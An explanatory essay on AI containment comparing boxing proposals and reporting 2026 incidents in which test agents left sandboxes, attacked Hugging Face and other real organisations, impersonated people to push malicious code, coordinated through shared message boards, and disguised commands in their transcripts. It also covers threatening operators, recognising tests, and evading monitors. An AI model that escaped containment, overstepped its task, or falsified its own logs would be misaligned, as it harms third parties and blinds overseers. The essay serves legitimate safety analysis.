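So far the argument has described the real room, but the AI acts on its beliefs about the room, which could be dangerously wrong. The reward the operator typed has always matched the number the computer stored, so the AI can't tell from experience which of them it should maximise. If it settles on the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that ends with someone altering the computer's memory.

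Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI start out sceptical of theories of the world that need more memory. It gives each theory an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the theory needs to predict events during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, needing ten more units of memory cuts a theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024. A theory in which the AI's rewards depend on outside events should need more memory, because it has to represent those events as well as the room. Cohen and colleagues prove that the AI will eventually settle on theories in which it can't use the outside world to raise its current rewards, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

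The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The true account of the world must be among the theories the AI considers, and the mentor's true way of acting must be among the ones it considers for the mentor. To be sure of this, the AI would have to consider something like every world a computer could simulate, which no real machine can do. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable".
- Any dangerous theory that is accurate enough must need more memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that successful neural networks tended to be larger when the task was larger. The networks ranged from 8 units wide, for balancing a pendulum, to 1,600, for a two-legged robot on difficult ground. This comparison is only loosely related to a theory that adds the outside world to a model of one room.
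- Nobody may tamper with the computer, and no information may leave the room while the door is shut.

The theorem also gives no date by which the AI will be safe. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the AI to learn early on that its rewards stop when the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

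Even if every assumption holds, the operator has to judge each answer without leaving the room. An operator who asks for a cancer treatment can't run a clinical trial before giving the reward, so the AI earns its reward by being convincing. Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe failure that people can fix by trial and error. If an answer proves wrong, a better-informed team can enter the room and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. This seems to understate the danger of acting on such answers, because a persuasive but mistaken design for a power station could kill people even if the AI gained nothing from their deaths.

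Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The AI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the threat because it doesn't care what happens there. They reply that the AI can reach the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But an operator who is unsure which actions would carry out the threat would have to ignore everything the AI had written, including the useful answers, which would make the setup close to Byrnes's box on the sea floor.

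### An AI that is paid only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual oracle", gives the AI no reason to influence its readers. The operators ask it to predict a number they can measure later, such as a company's profit. Usually they shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, there is an "erasure", in which nobody sees the answer and an automatic system waits for the true number, then rewards the oracle for accuracy.

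The reward is I × S(F, o), where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true number, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 if it isn't. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which gives the best average score to an oracle that reports the expected value of F. Since the reward is always 0 when people read the answer, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating them. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

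Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If a prediction was published, the company instead earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure, so the prediction partly fulfilled itself. A company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. As intended, the network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when they were published. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have done best to predict 10.5 for that company, because publishing that figure would make it come true. The experiment confirms that the reward teaches the intended kind of prediction, but it doesn't test resistance to manipulation, because the network could only output a profit figure.

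A prediction of what would happen if nobody heard it is especially useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), whose design builds on this one, notes that people who ask about future risks want a self-defeating prophecy, because they hope to prevent whatever it describes. An ordinary oracle that is rewarded for being right has a reason to predict disasters that people won't manage to prevent, or to phrase its answer in a way that helps cause them.

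The counterfactual oracle learns only when its answer is erased. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. After each erasure, someone must also find the correct answer without having read the oracle's. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must test the treatment. The operators must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The 2021 design avoids some of these difficulties by limiting erasures to the "planning world", a model that the system uses to choose its answer, so no real answers are erased.

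The counterfactual oracle protects its readers better than BoMAI does, but it can do less. BoMAI gets its rewards from a person who reads everything it writes, so it has an incentive to flatter or mislead that person. The oracle's reward doesn't depend on any reader, but an automatic system must be able to score its answers. That rules out requests for a good argument or a promising research plan, which BoMAI's operator could judge by reading.

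Both designs assume that the AI maximises the reward its designers define. A neural network trained on rewards might instead acquire another goal that happened to earn high rewards during training. If that goal concerned the outside world, the AI would still have an incentive to influence what happened after the door opened or people read its answer. The incentive argument therefore works only if developers have already shaped the AI's goals in one important respect.

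### Raising an AI in a world without computers

Another approach is to deny the AI the knowledge it would need to manipulate people. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) develops the idea of a simulated world in much more detail than Chalmers did. In a simbox, AI agents are born, live and die without any knowledge of our world. The simplest version could be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones might resemble Minecraft or a complete fantasy world. The simulated world has no computers, and the agents have no word for a simulation. Magic replaces technology, so developers can see how inventive the agents are and how they behave once they become very powerful. Usually only a few bits come out, such as a score, or none at all.

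Cannell argues that intelligence wouldn't be enough for an agent to discover the truth. A genius brought up in a village in 400 BCE might at best have become a Plato, because the knowledge needed for anything more didn't exist. An agent that grew up seeing a cartoon world would find our world as hard to picture as we find a fourth spatial dimension. As a further precaution, Chalmers had suggested running the agents' minds separately from the physics of their world. If they examined their own heads, they would find no brain to study or improve, and he thought they would probably conclude that mind and matter are different substances.

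But an agent doesn't have to know about computers to suspect that it is being tested. Cannell points out that human societies have repeatedly come to believe in a god who judges people after death. An agent with that belief might behave well only to earn its reward, and the developers would learn little about its real goals. Cannell therefore wants the designers to give their worlds religions without divine judgement, or with gods who judge people on something unrelated to kindness. But history suggests that the agents might invent the unwanted religions themselves.

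The world could also leak information about its makers. Using a language model trained on much of the internet as the narrator would be risky, because the agents mustn't learn what the internet contains. Cannell also allows for human players to guide the agents early in training, and these players would bring in habits and ideas from our world.

Cannell expects all this to take little more than ordinary development, since developers would test their designs in simboxes and then train only the best one on real-world data, which adds a single training run. That final training run looks like the weakest part of the plan. The final AI would share its design with the agents that passed the tests, but it would have learned entirely different things. A design that produced generous wizards in a simbox could produce a less generous agent when trained on the internet, and the tests would not reveal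 this.

### When the AI knows it is being tested

Cannell worries less about an agent breaking out of a simbox than about it realising that it is in one, which would spoil the test. Any box used for testing has the same problem. Babcock and colleagues expected capable systems to try to pass any test they recognised, whatever their real goals.

A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always passes their test, and an unsafe one fails 80% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. If an unsafe model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 17%. If it recognises half of all tests and behaves well whenever it does, it fails only 40% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to 37.5%. If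 it recognises every test, the chance stays at 50%, so the developers learn nothing about whether the model is safe from the one bit that the test releases from the box.

Cannell's remedy is hard to apply to the language models of 2026, since they learn from human text that includes public discussions of how to test AI. Developers can look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers would also need to know how often the model expresses the same suspicion in ordinary use, because suspicion distorts test results mainly when a model can tell tests from real use. A model that always thinks it might be in a test has a reason to behave well all the time.

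This makes realism part of the box's design. A bare sandbox with a fake company and three files may hold the model securely and still produce worthless results. Developers can make the test more convincing by adding real documents, real software and people who respond, but each addition gives the model more information about the outside world and more that it could use if it tries to leave.

### Can information be kept from leaking in?

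Even with carefully chosen training data, an AI might pick up information through side channels. In *Side-channels* (2022), David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, argued that developers can prevent this more easily than they might think. He distinguished information leaking out of a computer from information leaking in. Output leaks are very hard to stop because an outsider can use any instrument to pick up the computer's heat, sound and radio waves. A program inside the computer has no such instruments. If the computer correctly carries out a deterministic calculation, one that always gives the same result for the same inputs, the result can't depend on the room's temperature or on what is happening next door.

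Davidad sets two conditions for keeping a specialised AI from learning about subjects such as virology or human psychology. First, the sandbox must have error-correcting memory and no clock, network access or source of randomness. Second, the training data should be just as likely to occur in a universe with different physics as in ours, which *Side-channels* illustrates by imagining octopus-like beings in such a universe. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this second condition. Simulations of randomly shaped objects that obey Newton's laws would be more useful to engineers, but davidad regards them as potentially riskier.

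Readers of the post raised several objections. One was that computers round off long numbers, so the total of a list can depend slightly on how the hardware divides up the addition. Davidad replied that aliens might well represent numbers much as we do, but another reader argued that many small clues would add up. Physical faults are another possible leak, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory. Davidad cites measured rates of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimates that training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, takes 1 to 3 million device-hours. That gives 0.0002 to 0.06 faults per training run, so nearly all runs would have none. It is harder to rule out unknown processor flaws that would give the program some substitute for a clock.

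Davidad doesn't think laboratories meet either condition by default, but he thinks they could make large training runs deterministic with no noticeable loss of speed if they cared about it. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* goes further and puts the chance that an AI would learn virology from data that doesn't contain it at zero, on the grounds that the remaining errors are random and nobody can learn from random data. Real hardware can have faults that aren't random, so that conclusion is too strong. Even if it were right, it would only make it easy to control what information gets into the box. The AI's answers would still reach people, and signals from its hardware could too.

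### How much can an AI work out from very little?

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* warns against relying on a shortage of data. In the story, a civilisation of extremely intelligent humans notices that the stars are changing in brightness and finds that the changes encode simple pictures from outside their universe. Although the pictures arrive years apart, the humans use them to work out the physics of the senders' world and eventually learn enough to escape from the simulation they live in. Yudkowsky also suggests that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possibility by the third frame.

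This is fiction about an ideal reasoner, and it doesn't show how much a real AI could infer. But a little information can rule out many possibilities. Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no facts are enough to pick out one person from everyone alive, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. An AI can also reason about things it has never observed. Cohen and colleagues accept that a sufficiently advanced agent in their sealed room would infer that an outside world exists, so they try to remove its reason to care about that world instead of hiding it.

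Davidad and Yudkowsky can both be right, because the pictures in the story come from the senders' world and depend on its physics. Davidad's condition on training data would rule out those pictures, but it would also rule out almost everything people want a powerful AI to work on. Data about a disease describe the bodies of the people who collected the data, and a request to improve a computer chip may describe the hardware the AI is running on. The operators' questions are inputs too. If they ask for a cheaper way to make fertiliser, they reveal that they eat plants, use some kind of money, and can't solve the problem themselves.

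Removing facts about humans and computers from a language model's training data would limit its abilities even more. The model learns its language and much of its general knowledge from human writing, nearly all of which contains evidence about how people think. A novel from 1850 that never mentions computers may still teach it a good deal about persuasion. Developers could more realistically remove a few narrow subjects, such as the details of their own monitoring systems. The AI could still do its work without these useful facts about its box, but it would also still know a great deal about the people outside.

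## What happened when developers ran capable models in sandboxes?

Most of the evidence about boxing before 2026 came from proofs, games and thought experiments. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real systems or real people during tests of how well they could hack. In these tests, an agent usually has to break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of text called the flag. Testers often switch off the safeguards that make a released model refuse such work, to measure the most it can do.

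### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes on virtual computers in the cloud. For many tasks, the sandbox was meant to keep the agent off the internet and apart from other agents. But agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them reach an internal server that stored software packages and could download more from the internet. This gave the sandboxes an indirect connection to the internet, which many agents shared.

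The trouble began during training, about two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 12, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, an agent used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team saw both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

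OpenAI opened a security incident only on July 5, the day after heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server. Its security team blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also erased the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed the tests. By July 8, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, using previously unreported software flaws and credentials they had found exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20.

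By then the agents had also broken further into OpenAI's systems. On July 19 they used a recently disclosed Linux flaw to escape their testing environment, and they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. An alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, nearly eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet. In a separate run that day, another model found a signing key left by earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Babcock and colleagues had asked for a secure reset between tests to prevent this kind of carryover.

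### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

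The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, and many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into their targets, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key.

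OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so most of the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. Hundreds of the agents broke into another company even though they had nothing to gain from it. This is close to the Mario thought experiment, in which a system with no hostile aim leaves its box because it can get a higher score outside, except that OpenAI's agents were wrong about the score. Designs such as BoMAI try to ensure that an AI has nothing to gain outside its room, but whether the AI stays inside depends on whether it believes that.

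Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to take part. Others had doubts but then dropped them. One agent stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face would be unauthorised, but carried on after another agent posted "GO". A developer who tests one agent at a time would not see agents influence each other in this way.

The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, because they expected the scorer to read those records. They made some commands appear in the transcript as different commands. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Trustworthy logs were another of the requirements from 2016. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but they also made the investigators' evidence less reliable.

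METR's investigation had other limits. It mainly covered July 7 to July 13, so it did not examine the earlier training runs or the July 19 breach. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

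### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI had not turned on its monitoring of models' written reasoning for these tests. It later ran the current version of the monitor on the records and found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or testing. It also continuously tests its network barriers with simulated attacks, and since the incident it has strengthened its sandboxes and adopted a rule on pausing after alerts.

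OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the internal research model that had led the attack, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Its investigators had found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting answers by probing the systems around them. New training tasks reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and then stopping or asking for help.

OpenAI also measured how much difference its ordinary product safeguards would have made. With the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. These safeguards make an agent less likely to attack the sandbox without making the sandbox itself stronger.

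### Anthropic's search of its own records

The OpenAI disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems in six of those runs.

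These sandboxes were supposed to contain only a fictional network, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, left the machines connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet connection. It didn't have to break through a barrier to get out, and it mostly used basic methods such as trying weak passwords.

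In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that company to continue its attack. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

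The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had reached by the end of July noticed anything at the time. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and identified all three incidents the next day.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The models had said that they were in a simulation, and the company largely believed them. It has since changed its mind. A later alignment assessment reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, in tests that the first search had missed, and presents experiments on whether Mythos 5 had really been deceived.

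Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept going unless the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the history of the run, were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system. Anthropic calls the model's reasoning during the run biased, meaning that it interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also thinks the research model's decision to stop may have been lucky, since that model continued the attack in most reruns.

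Anthropic regards these as more serious examples of behaviour it had already seen. It had reported that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, took reckless actions such as using low-level access to look for users' credentials.

Here, the model's belief that it was in a test, or its habit of saying so, gave it a reason to behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that an unsafe model will recognise a test and behave well. Telling a model that nothing around it is real may therefore be dangerous if its containment is flawed. A new monitor that Anthropic tried, designed to read completed runs, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Monitors that check and block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

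Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, expanded its monitoring and set security requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also built a misconfigured test with no legitimate solution. In that test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

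### An open connection at the AI Security Institute

The AISI incident is different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Its virtual machines were meant to keep the agents away from its other systems, and they did. AISI's *Incident Report* states that no model escaped from its sandbox. The mistake was in deciding what the agents could do with their internet access.

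The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

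Most proposals for resisting persuasion concern gatekeepers, who know they are dealing with a confined AI. This maintainer had no role in the test and no reason to expect it. Separating the keyholder from the person who talks to the AI would not have helped, because the agent could already contact strangers.

AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time, which it is now preparing to do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. The institute will check that every task has a legitimate solution and will require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

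The three organisations took very different lengths of time to act:

| Case | Earliest known activity | Organisation acted | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 12 | July 5, then July 19 | A server crash, then a security alert |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | July 23 | A search of old test records |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | A further search of old records |
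| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | An alert about network traffic |

A sandbox can give developers early warning only if someone monitors it. OpenAI received warnings and did not act on them. Anthropic had complete records, but nobody had searched them for this problem.

### Were the boxes weak, or the agents too capable?

These incidents can be read as ordinary engineering errors. Anthropic left a network connected, AISI allowed more access than the test needed, and OpenAI connected its sandboxes to a shared server that could reach the internet. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for ignoring the May sighting, acting only when the server crashed, and then rebuilding it without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks.

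On July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable software around it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ptacek thought people were surprised only because they had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were better. Anthropic similarly believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended.

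The other reading is that every box has flaws that capable agents will find. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents still got out by combining flaws that were unknown at the time. Ordinary virtual machines may not be much better. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who set GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, against an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester had suspected that the model would get out, and "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt". Even harmless-looking features, such as support for a display, gave the model more to attack.

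Running more agents also raises the chance that one will find a flaw in the sandbox. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. If 20,000 agents work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (0.9999)^20,000, or about 86%. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. These agents were not independent, which made the problem worse because an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

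In a later passage, also quoted by Willison, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software, and that these instructions changed what other agents did. He argues that personal assistants would have the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that spreads from one machine to the next, if they could pass on instructions in the same way through email or shared documents. A strong sandbox around each agent would not prevent this if the agents could still write to something that the others read.

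The two readings are compatible. Each incident involved an error that competent engineers could have avoided, and the agents were good at exploiting the errors that remained. For boxing, the important question is whether agents still get out after developers have fixed the obvious mistakes. OpenAI's failed repair in early July is poor evidence on this because the repair was incomplete. A case from late September is more informative. Green reports that, after strengthening its defences, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached a remote chatbot by an unintended network route. This favours the second reading, since the sandbox still had an exploitable flaw. But this time OpenAI caught the agent, and there is no report of a break-in at another company.

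### How often agents take an opening

These incidents show what agents did after finding a way out, but not how often an agent that finds one will use it. Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure this. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and put something outside the sandbox that would help them finish.

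In situations designed to tempt them, recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave there much less often than earlier models. Since they usually stayed inside, this counts against the simplest version of the second reading, in which a capable agent will exploit any error it comes across.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested some inexpensive remedies. They told the model what its sandbox was for and what the rules were, gave it a way to report weaknesses, and had an automatic system check its actions before they ran. These measures cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of one in three to about one in 75. That would be a great improvement for a single agent, but if 10,000 agents each faced such an opening, more than 130 would still take it.

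Most of these remedies also depend on the model's cooperation. Telling a model the rules helps if it is willing to follow them, but a model that wants to escape could ignore them and not report any weakness it found. Siren is therefore better evidence about containing today's mostly cooperative models than about containing the hostile AI that boxing was originally meant to hold.

### What the 2026 record cannot show

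None of these cases tested strong containment. The sandboxes all had some network connection, intended or not, and fall under what Babcock and colleagues call light containment. Nobody has reported putting a model as capable as Mythos 5 in a sealed room, or on hardware like Guillotine, and letting it try to escape. The incidents are good evidence against relying on a connected sandbox alone, but we can learn little from them about heavier designs.

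Anthropic and AISI also intentionally ran their tests without the cyber safeguards that protect ordinary users, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic later found that the filters it uses for another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. The tests are useful for judging what a sandbox can do by itself, but they exaggerate the risk from a released product with several layers of protection.

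Outsiders also have to rely heavily on the companies' own accounts. In *When AI goes rogue*, an August 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, James Mickens calls the explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic plausible but says the public can't fully verify them. He praises both companies for disclosing the incidents, but adds that nobody outside them can tell whether similar escapes had already happened 100 times that year. Some of his more cynical colleagues suspect that companies publicise escapes to make their models look powerful.

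Mickens concludes that developers need much stronger sandboxes, as well as public agreement on how much to slow AI development for safety. He helped design Guillotine, so he has an interest in the first recommendation. But he and his colleagues published their warning before these incidents, when some people dismissed sandbox escapes as science fiction.

More cases have come to light since that interview. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this long before the public did. Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, and Green mentions a milder case involving Google's Gemini. There are probably other cases that nobody has found or disclosed.

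Successful containment is even harder to count, because sandboxes that work are rarely reported. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) is a rare account of the barriers around everyday products. It also shows how quickly containment can change. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, a level of access it would have refused to consider a year earlier.

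After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic ran a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which is the closest thing to a count of successes. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The tiny apparent failure rate may be misleading, because most of the transcripts probably came from tasks in which the model had no reason to leave, and because the reviewer was itself a Claude model.

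## Is containment as promising as other approaches to AI safety?

Capable agents escaped ordinary sandboxes in 2026, but every other way of making a powerful AI safe has weaknesses too, so containment should be judged against the alternatives. In the February 2025 LessWrong post, Oliver Kuperman called containment more intuitive and less complex than alignment. Kuperman thought that alignment could take decades to solve at current levels of investment, and that isolating a machine is a more definite task. Kuperman would make containment the immediate priority while research on alignment and interpretability continued.

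The full case for treating containment as an equal combines five claims:

- A box works without anyone knowing the AI's goals.
- Its builders can draw on decades of computer security.
- An imperfect box still helps, whereas imperfect alignment may not.
- A box buys time and makes it possible to run experiments that alignment research needs.
- The rival approaches are unproven too.

### Not needing to know the AI's goals

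Barriers work whatever the AI's goals are, which matters most during training. Steven Byrnes points out that an AI that learns from scratch will go through a period when its goals are unpredictable and possibly dangerous. Alignment training can't protect anyone during that period because it isn't complete. Byrnes thinks it is a terrible idea to run such a system on an insecure operating system with an unfiltered internet connection.

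Containment is supposed to let operators ignore an AI's goals, but this advantage shrinks once people start using what the AI produces. Suppose engineers ask a boxed AI to design a water-treatment plant. The AI's goals don't matter if the engineers can check every part of the design, but otherwise the decision to build the plant depends partly on whether the AI wanted to help them. The less they can check, the more they need to know about the AI's goals.

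Developers who build a box also have to estimate what the AI can do, and they can misjudge its abilities as easily as its goals. OpenAI tested its sandbox before July 2026, but its agents still found a way out.

### Decades of computer security

Engineers have worked on confinement since Lampson described the problem in 1973, and cloud companies run strangers' programs on shared machines every day. This work has produced tested tools and, perhaps more usefully, a public record of how those tools fail. A laboratory choosing a hypervisor can look up its past flaws. Alignment researchers can count the failures of current models, but they have no comparable record for systems capable enough to deceive their testers.

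The record of computer security isn't reassuring, though, since Babcock and colleagues found recent critical flaws in every major product they checked. Ordinary security also has an easier goal than AI containment. A company can usually accept some break-ins if it makes most attacks unprofitable and can restore its systems from backups. A catastrophe caused by an escaped AI couldn't be reversed that way, so containment would need a higher success rate than the security industry has ever had to reach.

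Security specialists and AI safety researchers disagree about what the recent escapes mean. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that the safety community has largely treated the escapes as a crisis for alignment, and look for a middle ground between the two fields. In *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds*, Booth (2026) describes a clash over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

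The incidents can't settle that argument because they required both flaws in OpenAI's sandbox and an agent inclined to leave it, so fixing either problem would have prevented them. The better investment depends on which problem is easier to fix and how widely the fix applies. Closing a network route stops every model from using it, but only in one kind of sandbox. Better training applies in every sandbox where the model runs, as long as the model keeps behaving as it did in training.

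### Is an imperfect box worth more than imperfect alignment?

Kuperman's most distinctive argument is that partial containment is still useful, whereas alignment has to be nearly perfect. A box that closes nine of ten escape routes at least forces the AI to spend time finding the tenth. But an AI with mostly good goals might still do terrible things, for example if it wanted to cure diseases but didn't care whether patients agreed to the treatment.

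The comparison is uneven because it judges containment on a fairly weak AI and alignment on a very powerful one. With models as capable as today's, partial alignment helps a great deal. Anthropic cut the rate at which its models reached outside their sandboxes by up to 96%, mostly with measures that relied on the models' cooperation. With a superintelligence, partial alignment might be catastrophic, but so might a box with one way out, since the AI would probably find it. Partial alignment and partial containment both become less useful as the AI becomes more capable.

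Containment does have one practical advantage, which is that its flaws are easier to fix. An engineer who finds an open route out of the box can close it without changing the rest of the box. Correcting a bad goal usually requires training the model further, which can change other behaviour, and developers may struggle to tell whether they have removed the goal or taught the model to hide it.

### The arithmetic of layers

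Partly reliable barriers look best when developers combine several that fail independently, because the chances of failure multiply. Three such barriers that each fail 10% of the time all fail together only 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that 1% of the time a single flaw defeats all three layers, such as a bug in shared software or an administrator's password that opens everything. The chance of failure becomes 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001), or about 1.1%, eleven times as high. A fourth layer with the same flaw would only lower it to about 1.01%. The developers would do far better to look for whatever the layers have in common.

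Repetition also erodes a small risk. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n attempts is 1 − 0.999^n:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one escape |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A thousand attempts could come from one AI trying for months or from a thousand copies that each try once.

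Of these assumptions, a shared flaw best describes how layers fail against a capable adversary. Independence is a reasonable model of accidents, because a power cut in one building doesn't make a software bug in another more likely, but an adversary looks for the one weakness that gets it through every layer. The 10% figure is also unreliable against a capable adversary, because it describes a particular class of attackers, and a better attacker is likely to do better against every layer. Even if the layers fail independently, all three fail together 12.5% of the time when each fails 50% of the time, and 73% of the time when each fails 90% of the time.

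The assumption that attempts are independent doesn't fit a capable adversary well either. The AI learns from each failure, so its later attempts are more likely to succeed, and 63% may be too low. But the figure could also be too high, because if the box has no flaw that the AI can find, every attempt will fail. Part of the 0.1% may reflect the developers' uncertainty about whether they built a good box, and that uncertainty doesn't give the AI a new chance of escaping with each attempt.

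An alarm lowers these odds of escape more than another layer would, and can make a probable escape unlikely even if it misses most failed attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, and the developers shut the AI down for good the first time it goes off. The chance that the AI escapes before then is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 1%, no matter how many attempts it would otherwise have made.

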